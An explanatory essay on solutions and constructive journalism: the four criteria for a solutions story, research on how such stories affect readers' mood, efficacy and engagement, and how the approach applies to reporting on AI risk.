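# Solutions journalism and constructive reporting in news coverage of AI risk

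## What makes a story solutions journalism

Solutions journalism is evidence-based reporting on a response to a social problem, including the response's results and limits. A solutions story about homelessness, for example, reports how well a housing scheme houses people. Solutions journalism is one form of constructive journalism, which adds solutions, nuance and dialogue with the audience to critical reporting. The two terms are often used as synonyms, as Bonelli, Boscolo and Tola noted in *Focus Report On Solution Journalism* (2022).

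*Explaining the Practice Acceptance of the Solutions Journalism Approach* (Miller, Shin and Cox, 2025) traces the idea of solutions journalism to a 1998 magazine article in which the journalist Susan Benesch urged reporters to look for the structural reasons why a programme succeeds. In 2010 David Bornstein and Tina Rosenberg began Fixes, a weekly New York Times column on attempts to solve social problems, from health insurance in Rwanda to mentoring in Baltimore. Rosenberg later wrote that the point was to report on these attempts rigorously, not to celebrate them. In 2013 Bornstein, Rosenberg and the journalist Courtney Martin founded the Solutions Journalism Network, an American non-profit that trains reporters. By the network's own count, its database, the Solutions Story Tracker, holds 17,700 stories from 2,200 news outlets.

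Four years later, Ulrik Haagerup, then head of news at the Danish Broadcasting Corporation, founded a Danish counterpart, the Constructive Institute (2017), in Aarhus to help news media regain trust. The Institute argues in *Why Constructive Journalism?* that coverage dominated by conflict and bad news leaves people thinking their societies are doing much worse than they are. Its remedy has three "pillars": a focus on solutions, coverage of nuances, and the promotion of democratic conversation. Solutions journalism belongs under the first.

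### The four criteria

In its guide *How do I know it's Solutions Journalism?* the Network asks for four things in every story, at least to some degree: a response, evidence of its effect, insight that others can use, and the response's limitations. They are easiest to see in an example. In June 2020 the city of Denver began a trial that Dee and Pyne (2022) evaluated in *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises*. A very short news story about it might run like this:

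> Denver now answers some emergency calls about people in distress with a mental health clinician and a paramedic in a van. They help on the spot, direct people to further care and call the police if they have to. Over a six-month trial, reports of minor crime in the areas served fell by 34 per cent relative to areas without the van, and violent crime did not appear to rise. Denver borrowed the design from Eugene, Oregon. Another city would need the van, the two staff and dispatchers who can tell which calls suit them. The trial covered only eight of 36 police precincts, in a part of town richer and whiter than Denver as a whole. Some of the fall in reported crime came from fewer citations for offences such as public drunkenness.

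The crime figure and the point about citations come from Stanford News (2022), and the finding on violent crime comes from Science News' *How having health care workers handle nonviolent police calls may impact crime*.

A solutions story has to centre on a response to a problem and explain how that response works. This version does neither: "Police are often the first to reach a Denver resident in a mental health crisis, and their arrival can raise the tension. The city says it is trying alternatives." The city's response appears only in the last sentence, with no explanation of how it works. This is a problem story, meaning one that covers a problem but includes little or nothing about responses. Researchers who test the effects of solutions journalism usually compare it with problem stories.

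Evidence means data or qualitative results that show whether the response works, which can include interviews with the people it reached. A story that says only "Denver will send a clinician and a paramedic to some emergency calls, and officials expect minor crime to fall" lacks this evidence because it reports a plan and a prediction but no outcome.

Insight is the vaguest of the four. The Network uses the term for the lessons that make a response useful to people elsewhere. Suppose the Denver story read: "A clinician and a paramedic now answer some distress calls in Denver. Minor crime fell by 34 per cent, though only in eight precincts over six months." This version includes the response, the evidence and a limitation, but a council in another country would not learn what it would have to hire, buy or change.

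A solutions story also reports the response's limitations, including what it does not do, what it costs and where it might fail. Without them, the Denver story might read: "Denver has found a better answer to street distress than the police. It put a clinician and a paramedic in a van, minor crime fell by a third, and any city with a van can do the same." The figure is right, but readers would come away believing more than a six-month trial in eight precincts can support. This is the main mistake to watch for in coverage of AI.

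### Good news, advocacy and failure

The Constructive Institute and the Network both reject the idea that their approach means positive news, though reporters new to it often suspect it of being soft. Lee (2026), in *The North Star*, reports that for the Institute, a piece that does not start from a problem in society is not constructive journalism. Lee interviewed Danish and Norwegian media leaders who had introduced constructive journalism in their newsrooms. One of them, Ingrid Tinmannsvik, formerly of the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, told him that the term is "both loved and hated, but more than anything it is misunderstood". The Network's *How do I know it's NOT Solutions Journalism?* lists seven "impostors", among them the heart-warmer (a child with a lemonade stand) and the silver bullet (a new gadget described as a lifesaver).

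The Constructive Institute wants to leave its audience inspired, hopeful and motivated, whereas the Network says in *Debunking Common Myths* that it aims to provide information that helps a society correct itself, not to make people feel better about the world. The difference matters because effects on mood are the best-established effects of solutions stories, and an editor could easily assume that a reader who feels better is also well informed.

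Advocacy, which tries to win readers over to a side, also departs from the method. The Network therefore excludes stories with a "donate here" button from its database and warns against the "favor for a friend", a piece that quotes only the organisation behind the response. In *Using solutions journalism to cover climate change*, two of its trainers, Arthur and Hotz, tell reporters to cut words such as "inspiring" and "genius" and, in most cases, the word "solution" itself. Calling journalism "constructive" does not rule out advocacy. The German broadcaster DW describes China's constructive journalism as an obligation to promote a positive national image.

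Campaigners and researchers also write persuasive hope messages, which are short texts meant to change what people believe or do by making them hopeful. The writer of such a message can choose facts for their effect and leave out a limitation that would weaken it. A reporter can't do this. By the Network's standard, a story that leaves out limitations is bad even if readers respond well to it.

A solutions story can cover a response that did not succeed. In *Finding a Solutions-Oriented Story*, the Network says it wants coverage of responses "regardless of how well they are working", provided that others can learn from the result. One of its examples is a college access programme in Yonkers, New York. More than 85 per cent of the students won a college place, but a year later nearly all of them had dropped out. College acceptance was a proxy measure, a countable substitute for the outcome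 people cared about, which was a degree. A story based only on acceptances would have presented the programme as a success.

In 2005 the American reporter Amy Costello made a film for the television series FRONTLINE/World about the PlayPump, a merry-go-round that pumps water as children spin it. The next year the First Lady, Laura Bush, announced $16.4 million to install the pumps across southern Africa. One of the donors told Costello that the film was the first thing she showed potential funders. In her 2010 follow-up for the series, *Troubled Water*, Costello reported finding children in Mozambique standing idle beside an empty tank, women who said the old hand pumps were easier, and a village whose PlayPump had given no water for six months. An unreleased report for the Mozambican government described pumps out of action for up to 17 months.

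That second film is a solutions story about a response that largely failed in the places Costello visited. It has evidence, and its lesson, as she explained in a *Reporter's Interview* with the programme, is that the pump suits large schools as a second source of water but does not suit villages. She also acknowledged that hundreds of the roughly 1,500 installed pumps might be working as advertised, and that nobody could know without visiting them. The first story had appealed to her, she said, because after years of reporting on war and disease she welcomed something that seemed to work and made children happy.

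The Network does not count stories about proposals that nobody has tried, such as a bill still before a parliament. It calls these "think tank" journalism. Its *Reasons Why a Story May Miss the Mark for Inclusion* also rules out a plan that has been announced, or even launched, if there is no information yet about its effect. In the Network's view, an unusually innovative response can make a good story even with thin evidence, such as early results from a pilot scheme, if the reporter admits how little is known and explains why it is news anyway.

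### How often published stories meet the criteria

Published stories often fall short of the four criteria. Miller and colleagues analysed 555 articles from the Story Tracker, published between 2009 and 2020 by outlets in the United States, Europe and Africa. Coders marked each criterion as present or absent. The average article met 2.2 criteria. Only 11.7 per cent of articles met all four, and 7.4 per cent met none.

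| Criterion | What the coders looked for | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Figures on the response's effect, or a person describing its effect on them | 62.0% |
| Response | Concrete steps that another group could follow | 56.2% |
| Limitations | Obstacles or weaknesses in carrying out the response or keeping it going | 54.1% |
| Insight | A possible effect later on, or beyond the setting of the story | 44.0% |

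Some of the shortfall reflects how the articles were scored. For the response criterion, the coders wanted something close to instructions, so an article that explained a programme clearly but in general terms could score zero. They were lenient on evidence, accepting a single participant's account, and only 37.1 per cent of the articles gave numbers on the effect. The sample also makes the field look better than it is, because the Network's staff had already screened the articles, accepting about half of submissions. Miller and colleagues expect stories from outside the database to do worse. The three regions did not differ significantly.

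The figure for limitations is the most relevant to hope. The coders found no mention of an obstacle or weakness in almost half of these articles, even though all of them had passed the Network's own screening. The method promises to report limitations, but readers of solutions journalism in those years had a fair chance of getting a story like the "any city can do the same" version of the Denver one.

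### From technology reporting to AI risk

Technology desks came late to solutions journalism. Nadler, Sridharan and Taussig (2019) argued in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that they needed it. Early internet reporters had cheered on the young companies, but by 2019 their successors had become watchdogs who moved from scandal to scandal and looked for villains. When Mark Zuckerberg called for new regulation that March, journalists questioned his motives, rightly in the essay's view, but someone skimming the coverage would not have learned what stronger regulation might look like. Lawmakers, American states and advocacy groups were working on answers, but the next scandal drew attention away from stories about them. The public had few ideas of how technology could work differently. When the three writers asked Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed News for a solutions-oriented technology story, he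 could not think of one.

The essay offers no count of articles to support its diagnosis, and Silverman is only one journalist. Still, the diagnosis led its writers to disagree with the Network, because they wanted reporters to cover untested proposals too. They suggested that American journalists may have fewer experiments in technology policy to report on, so covering only responses already in use would leave them with little to write about. They also wanted reporters to ask legislators and companies for their positions on specific proposals, and to point out when they dodged the question.

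Who is right depends on the story's purpose. An untried proposal can't show readers what works. But if the purpose is to show them that the present arrangement is a choice and that lawmakers could choose differently, a reporter who waits for results will publish after the choice has been made. Covering proposals for that purpose seems defensible, as long as the reporter makes clear that they are untried. The danger is that readers will assume the existence of a plan already gives them some protection.

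AI risk covers both harms that people already suffer and possible catastrophes. The present harms include discrimination by automated systems and fraud with cloned voices. The possible catastrophes include someone using an AI system to build a weapon of mass destruction, or people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. There are two broad kinds of response. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI governance consists of laws, standards, government testing and company commitments meant to limit harm from AI.

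Solutions reporters have not specialised in covering these responses. The AI stories among the twenty examples that Bonelli and colleagues collected mostly treat the technology as a tool, for instance for mapping illegal amber mining in Ukraine. In August 2026 the Network, short of staff, limited submissions to the Solutions Story Tracker to a few priorities that did not include AI: democracy, mental health, climate, student work and multimedia.

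The four criteria are also hard to apply to AI risk. Denver had crime reports from before and during its trial, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety technique has prevented, so the evidence is mostly proxy measures, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. Some governance measures are closer to plans than to responses that have been tried. The Open Notebook's *Solutions Journalism for Science Reporters* relays advice that suits both cases. Reporters should find out how a fix performs outside the laboratory, and they should not present something as viable when it is still more idea than reality.

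Solutions stories should leave readers with grounded hope, which is hope in proportion to the evidence that a response works, combined with a correct view of what remains undone. Reassurance here means the belief that a problem is better handled than the reported evidence shows. The two can feel the same, and hope can sometimes lower concern about the problem itself. Asking readers whether an article about AI safety left them more hopeful is therefore not enough to judge whether it served them well. One also has to compare their beliefs about the risk with what the reporter found.

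## How solutions stories change mood and the sense of being able to act

Researchers usually test solutions stories with an experiment. They prepare two versions of a news story, one about a problem and one that adds a response to it, and randomly assign each reader one version. Right afterwards, they ask the readers how they feel and what they think they can do. Because assignment is random, the two groups should differ only in what they read, so a clear difference in their average answers is an effect of the story.

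In a University of Oregon dissertation, *If It Heals, It Leads*, Maduneme (2025) ran such an experiment on 513 Americans, using stories about pollution from animal waste. The problem and solutions versions were about equally long, carried the same byline and photograph, and described the problem in similar terms. The solutions version then explained how American projects turn the waste into fuel. A third group read a short neutral piece on the topic. Participants then rated how well words such as "happy" and "afraid" described their reaction, how strongly they agreed with statements such as "My actions can contribute to addressing environmental pollution", and how willing they were to take steps such as backing public money for waste-to-energy schemes.

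*The effects of constructive journalism* (Mack, Jandura and Maurer, 2025) describes the steps by which supporters of the approach hope a story will lead readers to act. News of success improves readers' mood. People treat their mood as a clue to their own abilities, so readers who feel better also gain self-efficacy, the belief that they can do something about the problem. That belief strengthens their intention to act, and some of them then do.

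Confidence could also come directly from the facts in the story. A reader who learns that a scheme works has reason to believe in that particular measure (response efficacy), and may also come to believe that people acting together can deal with the problem (collective efficacy). Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory of how people react to frightening messages, relies on this direct route. In the model, people who see a serious threat try to reduce the danger if they also see an effective response within their power, but if they see only the threat, they try to reduce their fear, for instance by looking away.

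Whether readers' hope is grounded depends largely on where their confidence comes from. Confidence based on evidence can change as the evidence changes, but a good mood can make people confident about almost anything.

### What the reviews agree on

McIntyre and Lough (2023), in *Evaluating the effects of solutions and constructive journalism*, reviewed 22 experiments from 19 studies, all published by 2020. Every study that measured emotion found an effect. In *Reflecting on the state of constructive journalism research*, their own account of the review, they write that the stories make people "feel good, or at least less bad". They found no other effect as consistent, and they say it is premature to make sweeping claims about effects beyond emotion.

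The Constructive Institute's *Constructive Journalism Works* (2024) is more upbeat. It covers 18 peer-reviewed studies of adults who read or watched the news, plus six reports produced by the Institute or the Solutions Journalism Network. The Institute exists to promote constructive journalism, so its wording deserves some suspicion. The report concludes from five academic studies of self-efficacy that the approach "empowers news consumers", but says there is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about behaviour.

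The most recent and broadest of the three reviews is *Scaling solutions journalism* (2026), in which Herrera-Damas and Requejo-Alemán drew on 41 peer-reviewed studies and looked at newsrooms and storytelling as well as audiences. They conclude that solutions journalism consistently improves mood and "perceived efficacy" but has uneven effects on behaviour. "Perceived efficacy" can cover any of the beliefs defined above.

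| Review | Scope | Mood | Efficacy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre and Lough | 22 experiments in 19 studies, to 2020 | Effect in every study that measured it | Self-efficacy rose in 3 studies, not in 4 | 1 study found an effect, 2 found none, 1 was mixed |
| Constructive Institute | 18 studies and 6 reports, to April 2024 | Better in 13 of 14 studies | Self-efficacy rose in 4 of 5 studies | Effect in 1 of 3 studies |
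| Herrera-Damas and Requejo-Alemán | 41 studies, 2016 to 2025 | Consistently better | Consistently higher | Uneven |

Even the finding on mood is a little less solid than the table suggests. Mack and colleagues sorted about 30 experiments by outcome and listed 19 in which emotions changed as expected and six in which they did not. The Constructive Institute counts three of those six among its 13 successes. It accepted either more positive or less negative feelings as an improvement, which leaves a reviewer some room in how to classify a study.

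The reviews differ most on self-efficacy, partly because they cover different studies. Four of the Institute's five came out in 2021 or later, after McIntyre and Lough had stopped collecting. The newer results look more favourable, but some depend on a questionable measure. Thier (2023), in the University of Maryland dissertation *A New Journalism for a New Climate*, traces this measure to a 2014 report for the Solutions Journalism Network. The index combines three questions about whether readers think they can contribute to a solution, whether they think effective ways to address the problem exist, and whether the article influenced their opinion. Only the first concerns self-efficacy. Someone who has just read about a scheme that works will tend to say yes to the second even if they feel powerless. One of the Institute's four favourable studies, Overgaard's experiment with Facebook posts,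 used this index.

Only three studies in the Institute's review measured behaviour itself, by looking at whether people signed a petition or gave money, and two of them found no effect. The review's results for intentions were slightly better. Five studies found that readers became more willing to help others or the environment, and three found no change. Schäfer, Gorski and colleagues (2025) summarise the field similarly in *Solutions that Move Us?*, reporting generally strong emotional responses but no clear evidence that solutions motivate audiences.

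### Feeling better than whom?

Readers of a solutions story can feel happier than readers of a problem story either because the solution cheered them up or because the problem story lowered the other group's mood. Mack and colleagues criticize some experimenters for choosing extremely dramatic comparison stories, including one with a deliberately "catastrophic" frame. Dramatic coverage is known to upset people, so such an experiment can't show how much of the difference in mood came from the solution.

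Thier's experiment is useful here because it included a story on an unrelated subject. In May 2023, 368 Americans each read one of seven articles adapted from outlets such as Grist, NPR and the New York Times. Two were problem stories about climate change, one on food waste and one on wildfires. Four were solutions stories on the same topics, with either a government or a business leading the response. The seventh was about the James Webb Space Telescope.

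The solutions stories raised positive feelings by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale and lowered negative feelings by 0.42 points compared with the problem stories. Compared with the telescope story, however, none of the four solutions stories made readers feel more positive, and one made them feel less positive. Three of the four also raised negative feelings, by 0.55 to 0.82 points. A solutions story about climate change still tells readers about the problem. Thier's findings are better described as a smaller drop in mood than as an improvement.

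A tougher comparison is with heart-warmers, the inspiring stories that the Network lists among its "impostors". In *The effects of solutions versus 'heart-warmer' journalism on audience wellbeing*, 262 students in Australia and 249 in the United States each read three solutions stories or three heart-warmers on university topics. Readers of the heart-warmers reported more pleasure and a stronger sense of meaning. Readers noticed that the solutions stories dealt more clearly with a structural problem, but the two kinds of story did not differ in their effect on confidence in the community's abilities. Self-efficacy rose among the American readers of solutions stories but not among the Australians.

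The cheerful control group matters because a problem story both leaves out the response and is gloomier than a solutions story. If readers of the solutions story feel more capable, either difference could be the reason. A heart-warming story is cheerful but offers little evidence about a response, so any advantage the solutions story keeps over it is more likely to come from the reporting. In this comparison, the advantage in mood disappeared and even reversed. Some of the advantage in self-efficacy remained in one of the two countries, which is modest support for the idea that the facts themselves can give readers confidence.

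### From mood to efficacy to intention

To test the whole chain, researchers use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a story's effect on an outcome such as intentions passes through an intermediate step such as mood. They measure how much the story shifts readers' mood, then how strongly mood is associated with intentions after accounting for the effect of the story itself. They multiply the two results to estimate the effect that passes through mood. For a longer chain, from story to mood to efficacy to intention, they multiply three estimates.

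Maduneme found this longer chain in two experiments, the animal-waste study and one in which 511 Americans read stories about cancer. Some of the cancer stories covered only the difficulties of diagnosis and treatment, while others also covered ways of supporting patients. Some of the effects on mood were large. In the animal-waste study, the version people read accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in their positive feelings, but only 4 per cent of the variation in their negative ones. In the cancer study, it accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in negative feelings.

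In both experiments, readers of the solutions story felt better, people who felt better also felt more capable, and those who felt more capable had stronger intentions to act. In the cancer study, compared with the neutral text, the solutions story's effect on intentions was 0.23 on a standardised scale through mood and self-efficacy (plausible range 0.16 to 0.32) and 0.24 through mood and collective efficacy. Its total effect on intentions was 0.47, while the problem story's was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. In the animal-waste study, the pattern was stronger among people who cared more about environmental issues. The effect through self-efficacy rose from 0.13 among those who cared least to 0.24 among those who cared most.

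In the cancer study, Maduneme also estimated the path from the story through self-efficacy that bypassed mood, and it was negative, at −0.24. At any given level of mood, readers of the solutions story felt less able to do something about cancer than readers of the neutral text. This almost exactly cancels the 0.23 gained through mood, so overall the solutions story seems to have left self-efficacy about where the neutral text did. Collective efficacy was slightly higher overall with the solutions story than with the neutral text. In the animal-waste study, the paths that bypassed mood were close to zero for the solutions story.

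Any confidence the solutions stories gave readers came with their better mood, and the information about the response added none. This is a problem for the idea of grounded hope, because a more cheerful story with weaker evidence might have worked just as well. In the animal-waste study, the problem story raised collective efficacy directly. Maduneme suggests that people who feel threatened may persuade themselves that they can cope, as a defence.

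Another weakness in the evidence for this chain is that only the story was randomly assigned, not the reader's mood. Participants reported their mood, efficacy and intentions in the same sitting, and someone who already meant to act might well have answered all three sets of questions more positively. The results are compatible with mood causing efficacy, but they would look much the same if efficacy caused mood.

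Thier measured four kinds of efficacy: whether one's own actions make a difference to climate change, whether people can influence public affairs together, whether humanity can prevent the worst effects, and whether government policy can. The solutions stories raised none of them compared with either the problem stories or the telescope story, so efficacy could not explain their influence. One analysis did find a small indirect effect through belief in government for the government-led food-waste story, although that story had not measurably raised the belief. The solutions stories also did not measurably increase support for climate policy over the problem stories, with a difference of 0.13 points out of seven. The only clear indirect effect was through perceived threat. Readers of the solutions stories found climate change slightly more threatening than readers of the problem stories did,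 and those who felt more threatened supported more policy. This effect was only 0.04 standard deviations and appeared only for wildfires.

The two dissertations disagree less than it seems. Neither found that information about a response directly made readers of a solutions story feel more capable. Maduneme found that it did so through its effect on mood, but Thier did not test whether mood affected how capable readers felt. They also asked about different things. Many people can think of something they might do to prevent cancer, but Thier's participants had to react to the statement that their own actions were too small to help with climate change.

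Thier's sample may also have been too small. The comparison between solutions and problem stories involved 316 people, while the simulation study Thier consulted recommends 387 to detect an average mediated effect and 980 to detect a small one. Thier used published articles at close to their original length, whereas Maduneme trimmed and matched the stories. Thier's experiment is therefore more realistic, but its results are harder to interpret because the solutions stories were about two to four times as long as the problem stories.

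Thier also looked at whether a better mood makes people easier to mislead. Participants rated the reliability of statements about climate change, some of them false. The solutions stories had no clear overall effect on belief in the false statements. They made readers slightly more likely to believe them by increasing positive feelings, but slightly less likely by reducing negative ones. This is weak evidence, because the scale worked badly until Thier dropped the true statements. The effect through positive feelings fits one of Thier's suggestions, that people in a good mood may judge claims less critically.

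### When readers dislike the solution

A solution that clashes with readers' politics can make them more inclined to doubt the problem. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. In their experiments, Republicans agreed more with climate science after reading about a free-market policy than after reading about government regulation. The effect also appeared among liberals, who became more sceptical about the danger from violent intruders after a message against gun control.

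Thier tested whether news stories have this effect by comparing stories about government-led responses with stories about business-led ones. Readers at the conservative end of the scale were less supportive of climate policy after the government-led stories. The gap in support between the two kinds of story differed by 1.37 points out of seven between the most conservative and the most liberal readers, but the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 2.69, and only nine of the 368 participants were in the most conservative group. Thier also found a difference between this group and each of the other political groups, but those comparisons add little evidence because they all rely on the same nine people.

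Thier's evidence is thin on its own, though it agrees with Campbell and Kay's. Maduneme found no sign of resistance, and the solutions stories improved mood among both liberals and conservatives. Maduneme suggests this may be because companies that turn manure into energy appeal to people who favour markets. Reporters can't choose which responses to cover for their political appeal, but they should expect some readers to take a story about a new regulation as a reason to doubt the danger it addresses.

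### One story, read once

Almost all of these experiments measure what happens within minutes of reading a single article. They are good at showing that the article caused the reaction, but they can't show how long the reaction lasts or who would have chosen to read the story. Thier's survey software kept participants on the page for at least a minute, whereas readers of a news site can leave at any time.

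Testing people after a single story could also understate what solutions journalism can do. Thier points out that one example of collective action may not be enough to overcome years of gloomy coverage and low trust in government. A steady supply of such stories might be enough, but hardly anyone has tested this. In one exception, people listened to constructive news through Google Assistant for two weeks and, according to the Constructive Institute, became more critical of the negativity of ordinary news. This finding doesn't show whether they felt more able to act.

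Stated intentions need similar caution, because it takes little effort to say in a survey that one would support a local project, and people like to appear responsible. In an experiment Karen McIntyre published in 2019, a story about an effective solution left readers with fewer negative feelings than a story without one, but it didn't change their intentions or behaviour.

### Risks that few readers can influence

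Self-efficacy is worth measuring when readers can do something themselves, such as go for a cancer screening or vote for a flood defence. In an earlier experiment by Thier and Tong Lin, a story about a town adapting to floods increased readers' sense of control. Maduneme expects the effect to weaken when a solution requires expertise or when people face barriers they can't remove on their own.

Catastrophic risks from AI fit that description closely. Few readers can do alignment research, and fewer still decide when a company releases a model. An ordinary reader who doubts that they can personally prevent a loss of control over AI is mostly right. A story that removed this doubt by improving their mood would make their beliefs less accurate, even though an experimenter would record a gain in self-efficacy.

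Readers can still vote, join a campaign or write to a legislator, but to do so they need some belief that public pressure could move a government or a company (collective efficacy) and that the measure they are asking for would help (response efficacy). In Thier's data, people who believed more strongly that government could deal with climate change also tended to support climate policy more, by 0.43 points for each extra point of belief, both on seven-point scales. But the solutions stories did not raise that belief.

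Even if a story raises response efficacy, the belief that a response to a threat works, it might reassure readers without giving them an accurate idea of how well the response works. Suppose the story describes a new test that catches some deceptive AI models and misses others. To find out whether readers were overconfident in the test, a researcher would have to ask them how often they think it fails and compare their answers with the actual rate.

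## Clicks, reading time and news avoidance

A story can only affect the people who read it, and outside an experiment it competes with football results, messages from friends and the option of putting the phone away. Many editors hope that solutions stories will attract readers despite this competition and bring back people who are tired of bad news.

Newsrooms use the word "engagement" for at least four things: choosing a story, staying with it, sharing it and coming back for more. These don't always go together. An alarming headline can get a click from someone who leaves ten seconds later, and a reader can finish a long article on AI safety, learn a lot from it and want nothing more on the subject for a month. For coverage of AI risk, coming back matters most, because nobody can get an informed view from one article and the facts keep changing. News avoidance is a lack of this last kind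 of engagement, since it means deliberately staying away from news.

### Choosing a story

Between March 2015 and January 2016, the Huffington Post tested 50 pairs of headlines with the Center for Media Engagement, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin. The centre published the results in *Solutions Headlines* (2016). For each test, an editor chose an article covering both a problem and a possible solution, and wrote one headline that mentioned the solution and one that didn't. Visitors to the home page saw one of the two at random. In one pair, the solution headline was "How One Non-Profit Is Working To Curb Child Marriage In Rural India" and the problem headline was "Child Marriage Remains Stubbornly High In Rural India", which received 64 per cent of the clicks.

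Of the 50 tests, the solutions headline got more clicks in 28, fewer in 20 and the same number in two. If the two kinds of headline were equally attractive, a split at least this uneven would still occur about three times in ten. The Center also estimated that the solutions wording slightly raised each visitor's chance of clicking, but it had to assume how many people saw each headline, and the estimated increase ranged from one to nine percentage points depending on that assumption.

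Six of the solutions headlines contained the word "simple", and all six beat the alternatives. The Center then tested the word by asking 1,034 American adults to pick from lists of headlines. "Simple" made a headline about domestic violence less popular and made no difference to one about alcohol deaths. Hardly any response to AI risk is simple, and reporters who cover AI seem to lose nothing by leaving the word out.

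A much larger study seems to point the other way. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 experiments in which Upworthy, a website famous for its click-bait, showed visitors different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word meant about three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

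The two projects compared different things, however. Robertson and colleagues counted words such as "love" and "awful" from a dictionary of positive and negative terms, whereas the Huffington Post's editors varied whether the headline mentioned a solution. A solutions headline can still use negative words, as in one of the Center's examples, "Blackouts are a Major Problem. Here's a Fix." An editor could act on both findings by describing a response to a problem in sober language.

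Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks on Upworthy, although Robertson and colleagues had predicted an increase. Words associated with sadness did increase clicks. The researchers suggest that fear may influence what people share in public more than what they read in private.

Newer research weakens the case that bad news generally attracts readers. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* drew on headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world and found no average advantage for negative wording, though its effects varied widely with the reader's goals. In *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, Andersen and Shehata (2025) had people choose between positive and negative stories about Swedish schools over time. People generally preferred the positive stories, but those with a low opinion of the schools were more likely to pick the negative ones.

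An editor who puts a safety measure in a headline about AI can therefore expect little change in clicks. But the Swedish result suggests that, if people choose AI stories as they chose school stories, an article about a technique that works will tend to attract readers who already think the danger is overblown rather than those who expect the worst.

### Staying, leaving and wanting more

The belief that solutions stories hold readers owes much to an experiment that the Center for Media Engagement and the Solutions Journalism Network ran in 2014. They took articles from the New York Times column Fixes on childhood trauma in American schools, homelessness in American cities and the lack of clothing among poor people in India. For each subject they prepared one version that described only the problem and another that added a response to the same text. Each of 1,500 Americans read one of the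 six articles. Readers of the solutions versions said they were more likely to share the article and to read more about the issue and from the same author and newspaper. They were also more willing to get involved or give money.

The analysis has a serious flaw. The researchers asked participants whether the author had reported on a solution, and dropped the nearly half who answered wrong, along with a few others, which left 755. But readers of the solutions versions had answered correctly more often, so after the exclusions the two groups might have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. When the researchers added back the people who had failed the question, for a total of 1,443, solutions readers still felt that they had learned more, felt more inspired and believed more strongly that effective responses existed, but there was no longer a reliable difference in willingness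 to share or to read more.

In its 2016 follow-up, *Solutions Journalism & News Engagement*, the Center for Media Engagement measured behaviour as well as intentions. American adults read one of two articles about the working poor on a made-up news site. One covered their hardships, and the other also covered organisations that were helping them. The articles had the same headline and photograph and were almost the same length. In the 2014 experiment the solutions versions had extra text, so their readers may have responded simply to the additional information. The Center analysed 834 of the new experiment's 1,132 participants, after again dropping those who misidentified what they had read.

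The Center also ran two field tests on the website of the Deseret News, a newspaper in Salt Lake City. Visitors to the home page saw one of two versions of an article at random. The first test used the articles about the working poor, and the second used a pair about unemployed veterans.

| Test | Readers of solutions version | Readers of problem version | Extra time on solutions page | Bounce rate for solutions page |
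|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, December 2015 | 386 | 427 | About 30 seconds (25%) | Not measured |
| Field test, June 2015 | 976 | 563 | About 30 seconds (25%) | About 15 points higher |
| Field test, January 2016 | 128 | 219 | Nearly 10 seconds (9%) | About 15 points higher |

The bounce rate is the share of visitors who leave a site after seeing only one page. Readers stayed longer with the solutions versions, but those versions also had an exit rate five to nine percentage points higher, meaning that more people who had looked at several pages left the site from the story's page.

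The results of all three tests point the same way on reading time, which is some evidence, but each test has problems. In the experiment, the difference was only just statistically significant after the Center removed 21 people who spent 20 minutes or more on the page. It fell slightly short of significance when the Center kept them in and counted their time as 20 minutes.

The field tests had technical faults. In June 2015 the newspaper accidentally posted the solutions version elsewhere on its site too, so the Center used only the reading times and departures of people who came from the home page. The solutions version still had 976 readers to the other version's 563, although both had the same headline and photograph and visitors had no reason to prefer one before clicking. An even random split would produce a gap that wide far less than once in a million attempts. Either the site showed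 the solutions version more often, which would be harmless, or something else influenced who saw which version, which would make the comparison unreliable.

The veterans test was smaller, and its two versions had different headlines and photographs. The solutions version showed a well-groomed man in army fatigues at a desk, while the problem version showed an unkempt man holding a "homeless vet" sign. People who clicked on one picture may have had different interests from people who clicked on the other. After the test, a newspaper employee accidentally deleted the problem article, along with the final counts of comments and shares.

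The way the field tests measured time may also have skewed their results. The newspaper used Google Analytics, which normally timed a page by recording when the visitor opened the next page on the same site. If the visitor left the site instead, the software had no end time. Unless the newspaper had changed this setting, its reading times excluded everyone who left the site after the article, and more readers of the solutions versions did so. The extra seconds could then partly reflect which readers remained in the data.

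The Center doesn't know where people went when they left. It suggests that some may have gone to look for organisations working on the problem, which would be good for the reader but not for the newspaper. Others may have felt that they knew enough. A newsroom can't tell from its statistics whether someone left an article on AI regulation to read the bill or because the problem seemed to be under control.

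In the experiment, the Center asked participants whether they intended to read more articles about the issue. Solutions readers averaged 3.32 on a five-point scale and problem readers 3.48, whereas in 2014 solutions readers had scored higher. Solutions readers may have been less curious this time because the story felt complete or because it reassured them. But the gap is small, and the Center compared the groups on about fifteen questions, so it could easily be due to chance. The Center found no difference in willingness to read more from the same author or site.

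The Solutions Journalism Network paid for the 2016 experiment and field tests and shared the cost of the headline tests with the Center. The Network had an interest in favourable results, but the Center also published unfavourable ones and warned that solutions journalism is "not a panacea for audience engagement".

### Sharing and trust

Solutions readers were more willing to share the article than problem readers in the 2014 experiment, but less willing in the 2016 experiment. The Center also counted actual shares and comments in the 2016 experiment and the first field test, and found no significant difference. The field test count is doubtful because the solutions version was accidentally posted twice.

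In its 2024 review, the Constructive Institute also found that most studies showed no change in sharing or commenting, although constructive stories tended to attract more likes.

| Outcome | Studies with a positive effect | Studies with no effect | Studies with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sharing | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Commenting | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Intention to engage further with the topic or the news | 4 | 6 | 0 |
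| Trust | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Eight of the nine studies of liking, sharing and commenting measured what people said they would do, and only one recorded what they did. The Institute concludes that constructive journalism is "likely" to make people engage further with the topic or the news. That is a generous reading, because more studies found no effect than found an effect. Two studies are counted in both groups.

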